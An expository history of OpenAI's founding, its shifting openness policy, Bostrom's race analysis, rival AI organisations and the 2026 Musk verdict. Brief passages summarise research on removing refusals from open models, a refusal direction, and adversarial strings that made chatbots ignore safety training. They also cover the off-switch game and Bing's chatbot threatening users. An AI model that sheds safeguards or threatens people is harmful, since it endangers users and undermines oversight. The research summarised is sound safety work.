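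Bostrom thought openness was good in the short term, because giving software to one more person costs almost nothing. The gain would be small, since the large firms already published so much. In the long term, a general rule of openness might slow research if firms could no longer profit from their ideas. A single laboratory that chose to be open would probably speed up progress a little, but even this was uncertain. Bostrom cited an economic model in which free research by a philanthropist discourages a larger amount of commercial research.

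For the long term, Bostrom separated two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. But Bostrom expected one laboratory's openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress.

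He was more concerned that openness would bring competitors closer together. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished, a leader that is nine months ahead can stop to do it. If publication has cut its lead to three months, it will lose first place by stopping, perhaps to a competitor that skips the work. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With many competitors close behind, at least one is likely to go ahead without safeguards.

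How open publication affects the concentration of power depends on what is scarce. Bostrom used a simple model in which building an AI takes several key ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in a given time. Ten people working together then have a 65% chance of finding each one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of success (0.1³) and the group has about a 28% chance (0.651³), so the group is some 280 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the chances are 10% and 65%, and the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

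Open publication helps small groups when ideas are scarce, and helping them was roughly what OpenAI's founders wanted. It helps them much less when computing power is scarce, because whoever owns the most computers can make the best use of everyone's published ideas. Publishing was a sensible way to weaken Google only if ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers, as Sutskever still believed in early 2016.

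Bostrom also questioned Altman's claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may end up with near-copies of the same system, all with the same flaw. Several AIs might balance one another without protecting people, just as competition among modern humans did not protect other hominid species. Attack may also be easier than defence. If biotechnology made it cheap to create a destructive microorganism and very expensive to stop it, the danger would grow with the number of people able to create one, no matter how many other people had good intentions.

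He also found advantages in openness. Developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, and outside researchers can spot dangers that a developer would prefer not to see. Developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to cut corners. Openness also looks better to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because nearly 1% of them die each year and faster progress might save some.

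His most practical conclusion was that a laboratory could be open about some things and not others.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Code and scientific ideas | Useful now, but harmful near the end of a race |
| Data | Similar to code, with privacy as an extra difficulty |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, unless they reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
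| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because they build trust between competitors |

This supports much of Sutskever's plan. If dangerous AI was decades away, anything OpenAI published in 2016 would have spread by then anyway, so being open early and closed later could avoid most of the harm. But Bostrom argued that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share, so its competitors have no reason to relax and the public has no protection against a monopoly. OpenAI had to choose between the benefits of early openness and those of a binding commitment, and in his email Sutskever gave up the commitment.

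Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed. She reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about this, and that many of them were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. Researchers concerned about safety were therefore on both sides of the dispute.

### What OpenAI released and withheld

OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, said that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", according to the text Willison reproduces. OpenAI cut this passage in 2018. Keeping the promise would not have required OpenAI to publish any code, but it would have required OpenAI to share its plans, which were among the things Bostrom most wanted laboratories to share.

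That April, OpenAI had also published a charter saying that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This was close to what Bostrom recommended.

The policy had its first prominent test in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing to train it.

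GPT-2 was not very dangerous, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. But the delay in releasing the model did little harm and gave other researchers some months to study how to detect machine-written text. It also showed that one laboratory can hold a model back only briefly when its methods are public and the equipment is affordable.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020 but did not release its weights, and instead sold access to the model over the internet. OpenAI said it did this because it needed the income, few others could run so large a model, and it could cut off people who misused it. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share as much as it had.

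Ilya Sutskever had predicted in a 2016 email that OpenAI would become less open, so the change was not a sudden reversal. But the email gave only the danger of unsafe AI as a reason, and by 2023 secrecy also protected a valuable product. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because both led to the same decision.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Altman wrote in an online discussion that month that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed. On 5 August OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under the Apache licence. They were its first language models with public weights since GPT-2, but it did not publish the training data.

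Before the release, OpenAI's staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This was a much better test than anything OpenAI had done for GPT-2, because it accounted for what other people might do to the weights, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, without releasing the weights, so in practice it was now releasing the weights of models somewhat behind its best.

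### The evidence since 2016

The clearest case of publication helping a challenger catch up is OpenAI's. A year after Google's researchers published the transformer, OpenAI used it to build the first GPT. By the end of 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google's management, and Google then became more secretive. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean had told researchers to publish only after Google had turned their work into products, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months. Openness had helped narrow the gap between the competitors, and it declined once they were close, much as Bostrom had warned it could.

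Open models also trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average, according to an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A lead that short would leave a developer little time for a six-month safety project, although other factors also keep the gap small, such as competitors buying the same chips and hiring the same people.

Publishing a model's weights creates a further problem, because the company cannot then withdraw them or control what people do with them. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used one GPU and less than $200 to remove almost all refusals from the largest one. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported the same year that offenders were using openly available image software to produce sexual images of children, a serious harm that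 does not depend on any theory about superintelligence.

But much of the best safety research by outsiders would have been impossible without public weights. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models in 2024 and found that a single direction in each network's internal calculations largely determined whether it refused a request. Their finding helps explain how refusal works, but anyone can easily use it to switch refusal off. Publishing a safety result can therefore undermine a safeguard, which complicates Bostrom's view that openness about safety research is almost always good.

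Systems from different developers can fail in the same way, as Bostrom feared, which bears on Altman's hope that many AIs would check one another. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made a chatbot ignore its safety training, and many of the same strings also worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI and Google. This may be partly because one of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. After the study, the companies could work on the weakness.

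In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and that the government should monitor the risks. It reasoned that an open model should be judged by what it lets people do beyond what they could already do with closed models or a search engine. That can change as models improve, so a finding about 2024 models is weak support for releasing much more capable ones.

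## What other organisations were founded or proposed at the time?

Eight days before OpenAI's launch, the University of Cambridge (2015) announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which would mainly study the effects of AI rather than build it. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, was giving the centre £10 million. Donors, governments and the platform firms set up several other organisations between 2014 and 2017.

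| Organisation | Founding money | Legal form | Stated reason | Was competition between firms the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (2014) | Paul Allen's own money, no total announced | Non-profit institute | Contribute to humanity through AI research | No |
| Future of Life Institute's research grants (2015) | $10 million from Musk | Grants from a non-profit, mostly to universities | Keep AI robust and beneficial | No |
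| Leverhulme Centre (December 2015) | £10 million | University centre | Explore AI's opportunities and challenges for humanity | No |
| OpenAI (December 2015) | $1 billion promised | Non-profit company | Benefit humanity without needing a financial return | Yes in private, where the founders feared Google would win |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (August 2016) | $5,555,550 | University centre | Establish AI safety as a research field | No |
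| Partnership on AI (September 2016) | Grants from the firms, amount not published | Non-profit | Public understanding and best practices | No, although the founders were competitors |
| Vector Institute (March 2017) | More than C$150 million | Non-profit institute | Keep and attract AI researchers in Canada | Partly, because firms were hiring them away |

Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016) quotes Ghahramani saying that machine learning was advancing at "a tremendous pace" and that people needed to understand where it was leading. His concern about speed would apply just as much if one company were doing all the work.

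These organisations followed four strategies. OpenAI and the Allen Institute built advanced systems outside the large firms. The Future of Life Institute and the centres at Cambridge and Berkeley supported safety research without building such systems. The Vector Institute tried to keep talent close to universities, and the Partnership on AI tried to get the firms to cooperate.

### Building systems outside the firms

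Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft, opened his institute in Seattle in January 2014 and hired Oren Etzioni to run it. The institute worked on problems that Allen thought other laboratories neglected, such as giving software common sense. Its researchers could take their time and publish nearly everything because Allen was not trying to reach AGI before Google. In 2018 he pledged a further $125 million over three years.

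One of the institute's projects, Aristo, answered questions from school science exams. In 2016 the institute ran a public contest on questions for American eighth-graders, who are about 13, and none of the several hundred teams scored above 60%. By 2019 Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on New York's eighth-grade exam, excluding those with diagrams. Much of the improvement came from language models that Google and Facebook had trained and given away, so even a well-funded independent laboratory relied partly on the platform firms for its best-known result.

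The institute, now called Ai2, has since trained language models named OLMo. It publishes their training data and code as well as their weights, which lets outsiders study how a model's training affects its behaviour. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for this work, about half of it from Nvidia.

Ai2 is probably too far behind the largest firms to make a race more dangerous, but for the same reason it could not stop Google from being first.

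### Safety research without the systems

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, months before Altman proposed a laboratory to him. That July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants, an average of roughly $190,000 per team. One grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Nick Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER also helped to develop the proposal for the Leverhulme Centre.

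The Leverhulme grant was worth just over $15 million and was meant to last ten years (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). It paid for work at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. That is about $1.5 million a year for four universities, roughly the combined salaries of the Facebook employee and the Google employee on Brockman's list.

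Stuart Russell, who led the Berkeley part and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, started his own Center for Human-Compatible AI there in August 2016. It was to study value alignment, which Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes as training systems to understand what a person really wants. The main donor was the Open Philanthropy Project, backed by Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had wanted to govern his laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains that an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and work on it. The Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute also contributed, according to TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center* (2016). The same few donors and professors were therefore behind much of this research.

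In 2016, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, published an early example of this work, called the off-switch game. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average if the person knows which case is true, because they will stop the plan if it would do harm. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it weakens if the person often judges badly.

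Such research could help in a race if it made precautions slow teams down less. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If better methods halved that reduction for every team, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader's safety level could be 2Δ/e instead of Δ/e. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

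But academics could not make a firm use their methods, and the most widely used method of the period came from two laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2017 their researchers jointly trained software by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. This made ChatGPT more useful as well as better behaved, and ChatGPT then made the competition much fiercer.

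Several of the academics also went to work for the firms. Ghahramani became Uber's chief scientist in 2017 and later moved to Google. Murray Shanahan, who led the Leverhulme Centre's work at Imperial, joined DeepMind in 2017. Dragan left to lead DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment. They may well have had more influence at the firms than at a university, but the universities had employed them to do independent work.

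Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists both university centres as partners. The Leverhulme Centre opened in October 2016, so its ten-year grant should be ending about now. Its Oxford partner, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre a second grant in 2021, worth about $11.4 million over five years.

The Future of Life Institute has moved towards campaigning. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not. The institute now has more than 35 full-time staff, according to the description under Conn's copy of OpenAI's announcement. In March 2026 it began working with Florida's state agencies on a form for reporting harm from AI and on training for crisis counsellors. Firms can ignore the results of technical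 research funded by grants, so an organisation worried about a race had good reason to turn to governments.

### Keeping researchers in Canada

Hinton and other Toronto researchers helped found the Vector Institute because so many people trained in Canada were leaving for American companies. The federal and Ontario governments paid for it, along with a large group of companies that included Google. Hinton became the institute's chief scientific adviser while continuing to work for Google.

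In May 2017, about six weeks after the launch, Uber hired Raquel Urtasun, one of the institute's co-founders, to run a new self-driving laboratory in Toronto. Uber also promised the institute C$5 million. Toronto fared much better than Carnegie Mellon had when Uber hired 40 people from it. Urtasun stayed in the city and kept a part-time post at the university, where she could still supervise students, though she now worked mostly for Uber.

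An institute like this can protect teaching and support experts who can check firms' claims about their systems. It is unlikely to slow a race, because the shortage of trained people was one of the few things holding the firms back in 2015, and the institute's sponsors wanted more graduates to hire. Sharing staff with firms also makes those experts less independent. Hinton held a position in Toronto throughout his time at Google, but he still left the company in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google.

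Canada's 2021 budget set aside up to C$443.8 million over ten years for its national AI strategy, which supports the Vector Institute and two similar institutes in Montreal and Edmonton.

### Coordinating the firms

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Its members would do research and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, transparency and reliability, according to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). The founders did not intend it to lobby governments. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that the partnership would break down barriers between the companies' AI teams.

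Academics had wanted a lasting channel between universities and industry, and a recent roundtable had recommended one. Hager (2016) of Johns Hopkins University welcomed the Partnership as such a channel. His post included contributions from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the Partnership's founders, so it was not an independent assessment.

Companies and non-profit organisations have equal numbers of seats on the Partnership on AI's board. In January 2017, Apple took a seat and OpenAI's Dario Amodei received one of the non-profit seats. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* says that the directors do not decide the results of individual projects, which is meant to stop companies from suppressing unwelcome findings. Companies also place no conditions on how the Partnership uses their general contributions. These are sensible protections for its research, but they do not oblige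 members to follow its recommendations.

Such an organisation can help most by sharing information. In 2020 the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that includes Google Photos' "gorilla" label and Microsoft's Tay. Developers can consult it and test for faults that have already occurred in other systems. Such warnings do not always work, since Google made its labelling mistake after Flickr had made a similar one.

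To slow a race, every leading firm would have to follow an agreement on speed or minimum precautions, like the common rule in Gan's model. The Partnership never had the power to impose such a rule, and competitors who privately agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law. In January 2017, a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar, California, produced a principle addressing this problem: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk signed, but the principle included no way to check whether anyone complied.

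The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the organisation changed its corporate members' attitudes. Baidu also left in 2020. It had become the first Chinese member in October 2018, according to the *Partnership on AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a separate organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, to cooperate on the safety of their most advanced models.

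The Partnership now has more than 100 partners and gets 53% of its revenue from companies. Its latest list of partners includes OpenAI and all the founding firms, but not Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, or Musk's xAI. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes a public tracker, announced in July 2026, on which organisations can report their own progress. Ten years after the firms promised to formulate best practices, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, acknowledged in a press release that the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof. By proof she meant "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice, according to the release, which the radio station KBEW 98 Country carried.

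### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's founders tried to change who controlled their laboratory after selling it to Google. The ethics board they had negotiated as part of the sale met only once, and they spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had told staff of the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. One proposal was to adopt a legal structure used by non-profits. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes her account that they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. OpenAI's founders had made almost the same argument against Google's ownership of DeepMind.

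Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google told DeepMind that a non-profit structure made no sense after all the money Google had spent. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and few other backers could have covered losses that large. Hassabis told his staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review their work. Publicly, DeepMind said only that it had explored different structures and still had "operational autonomy".

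Making DeepMind independent of Google would have answered Musk's main complaint and might have reduced the hostility between the laboratories, though it would not have slowed DeepMind's research. The effect on hostility might have been small, because by 2017 OpenAI's founders also distrusted Hassabis himself.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented the merger as an attempt to keep up with competitors. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory until 5 August 2026, when he became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google did not appoint another chief executive for DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs its daily operations from California and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

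Several engineers told Fortune they feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

The ban on military use that DeepMind's founders obtained in the 2014 sale was no more effective than the ethics board. Whatever its legal force now, it did not stop Google from agreeing in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and in May some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union.

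According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a forum commentary, Hassabis now wants a standards body within the US government to oversee every company that builds the most advanced models. He compares it to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could restrain Google's American competitors as well as Google, which an agreement between DeepMind and its owner could not have done.

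## Could a non-profit laboratory stay out of the race?

A non-profit can do good AI research without racing anyone, as the Allen Institute did, if it accepts that others may get ahead. OpenAI's founders wanted to build the first general AI, and in 2017 they concluded that this would cost far more than donors were likely to give. OpenAI had the independence that DeepMind's founders failed to get from Google, yet in 2018 it was renting computers from Google. That December, Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft.

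### What came of the $1 billion

The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI (2024). Tax filings roughly confirm this. TechStory's report on the filings puts total donations up to 2021 at $133.2 million and adds that Y Combinator's research arm, one of the backers named in the launch announcement, never gave anything. Donors therefore gave about 13% of the $1 billion pledged. Brockman and Altman had originally planned to raise only $100 million, and donations exceeded that. But Musk had promised to cover whatever others did not, which would make him responsible for the shortfall.

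The founders also looked for cheap computing. In September 2016 Microsoft offered them $60 million worth, at list prices, for $10 million over three years. In return, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's framework CNTK and "evangelize" both it and Microsoft's cloud service to other researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the term sheet and the replies. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion. Four days later one of Musk's aides described a new version worth $50 million, which required no promotion and let either side leave at any time. Musk accepted it as long as Microsoft did not heavily publicize it.

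Microsoft evidently hoped that respected outsiders at OpenAI would use its tools, as others were using Google's TensorFlow. OpenAI avoided any obligation to do so, but within a year of its launch Microsoft, a platform firm, was subsidising the laboratory's computing power, the input it could least afford.

### Sutskever's memos of June and July 2017

In early 2016 Sutskever thought large computer clusters mattered less than ideas. He changed his mind because researchers had since learned to train one network on hundreds of GPUs, by giving each GPU a different batch of examples. Until recently, he wrote to Musk in June 2017, a firm with thousands of GPUs could run many experiments at once, but it could not finish one large experiment much sooner than a university could.

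Facebook's researchers had just used this method to train a standard image network in one hour on 256 GPUs. Eight GPUs took 29 hours, so 32 times the hardware gave 29 times the speed. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

In July he added that he thought breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers cannot keep a problem in their heads for much longer than that. At Facebook's rate, a model that takes ten days on 256 GPUs would take 290 days on eight, so a small group could still have the right idea but would be slow to test it.

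The July memo, which OpenAI later published, also estimates what the competitors had. The last column divides each figure by 256 to show how many experiments the size of Facebook's a laboratory could run at once.

| Laboratory | GPUs | Experiments at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in July 2017 | 600 | 2 |
| OpenAI's target | 5,000 | 19 |
| Facebook AI Research | 15,000–20,000 | 58–78 |
| Google Brain | about 100,000 | 390 |

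These are Sutskever's guesses about OpenAI's competitors, and he was asking for money when he made them. But even if Google Brain had only a fifth as many GPUs as he thought, it still had more than 30 times as many as OpenAI.

Sutskever's immediate request was modest. The extra 4,400 GPUs would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. At that price, about $2,700 per GPU, Google Brain's 100,000 would have cost $270 million, twice what the non-profit ever raised in donations. Sutskever also wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI, but $10 billion is about 75 times the total donations.

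Several of his forecasts were wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he expected his team to solve adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier) by the end of August. His forecast about money was right in direction but, if anything, too low, since Microsoft alone later committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

The 2015 plan depended on researchers being the scarce resource. Once hardware was scarce too, hiring the best researchers was no longer enough, and publishing their ideas could help competitors with more hardware. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach the scale to compete seriously with Google. He added that continuing to publish might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance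 and apply it at a scale OpenAI couldn't match. Bostrom had given the same warning in general terms two years earlier.

Karpathy's argument applies only to a laboratory that wants to win. A group that studied safety or checked other people's systems could have operated for years on $133 million. But Sutskever's first requirement for OpenAI in the July memo was to have the best AI results each year.

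### Musk's departure

Under the new plan Brockman set out in July 2017, OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of that year, a company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. Musk was open to it. According to notes OpenAI has published, he said on a call that September that they had to work out how to go from a non-profit to an "essentially philanthropic" company. To that end, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation on 15 September. The directors of such a company must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' returns.

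The talks failed over control. OpenAI says Musk insisted on absolute control, but in his email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" and that this would change quickly. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. Sutskever and Brockman replied a week later that he might well decide to keep control once AGI was near, whatever he intended now. Musk ended the discussions within minutes. He told them to start something on their own or continue as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they had committed to staying.

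Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had been operating "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running courtroom report. According to the same report, OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, against a goal of $100 million. Its major donors included Hoffman's and Moskovitz's foundations, Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

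In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. The plan worried some of OpenAI's safety researchers, and Musk refused to support it. He wrote on 31 January that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and should grow much faster, perhaps through Tesla. Brockman answered that people had an appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it, a difference that largely decided what OpenAI became.

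Musk left the board in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at 0%. He told the others that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and it did turn out to need billions.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The draft that Altman sent to Musk gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

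A promise like this could greatly improve safety in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI and 0.6 ahead of the next laboratory, and every team has an enmity of 0.5. While OpenAI competes, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If OpenAI stands down, the leader is 0.6 ahead of its nearest competitor and can take full precautions. But the leader has to believe the promise in advance, or it will already have cut its precautions by the time OpenAI withdraws.

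The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a value-aligned project that was ahead might not have kept it out of the race. OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were value-aligned, and its founders distrusted Hassabis, who ran the laboratory most likely to be ahead. The promise would also not help if OpenAI was ahead, or if two laboratories were level and each thought itself the more careful. The same charter commits OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI therefore had to keep competing until a project it trusted was clearly ahead.

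OpenAI has never announced that another laboratory meets the condition. Anthropic seems an obvious candidate, since several of its founders were senior staff at OpenAI when the charter came out.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company under the non-profit's control. OpenAI gave its reason in a draft of the announcement: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. A year earlier Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

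The cap on investors' returns resembled the windfall clauses that Bova and colleagues later studied, except that only one firm had adopted it. It might have made others less opposed to OpenAI winning the race. But a limit of 100 times their investment is so high that it would hardly have affected how investors behaved during the race.

The non-profit's control had its hardest test on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after his dismissal he was chief executive again, under a largely new board. The old board had the legal power it needed, but it could not stop the staff from taking their knowledge to Microsoft, which already supplied the computers. The board never said publicly that it dismissed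 him over the speed of development, so the episode tested its control more than its caution. But if a board cannot dismiss its chief executive, it probably cannot make him slow down either.

In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would give up control of the business. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets in February 2025, and the board refused. *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* reports that some experts suspected he mainly wanted to make the restructuring more expensive. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's purpose.

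OpenAI has had its present structure since 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the shares (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

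This gives the foundation strong formal control, but the two boards had almost the same members. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sat on the foundation's board without a vote on the company's, and a second director was to be in the same position within a year. The profit cap has also gone. Instead of a claim to everything above the cap, the foundation now owns ordinary shares, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If AGI earned the enormous sums for which the cap was designed, most of the money would now go to other shareholders.

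Microsoft's rights fit the 2015 plan even less well. The founders had wanted to keep the first AGI away from platform firms such as Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's contract lets it keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk sued over this history in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that any harm to him had to fall after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, and that the jurors found it came earlier. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day.

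The emails help explain the finding. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of the profit-making company, and Musk asked only that it state clearly that he had no financial interest in the company. He complained of a "bait and switch" in October 2022 but did not sue until 2024.

Musk lost on a technicality, and *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (International Business Times, 2026) points out that the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept its word or establish Musk's version of what the founders promised. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that no binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit had ever existed.

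Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer's headlines about an appeal concerned another case. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that Musk's company xAI gave notice of an appeal in July in its trade secrets lawsuit, which a different judge had dismissed.

### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, from 2021 but did not let the public use it freely. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean had told Google's staff the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would damage its reputation. Within weeks The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake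 about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who had tried Bard before its release called it "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it.

Microsoft was in as much of a hurry. It put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine that February. Within days it had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist. The New York Times quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

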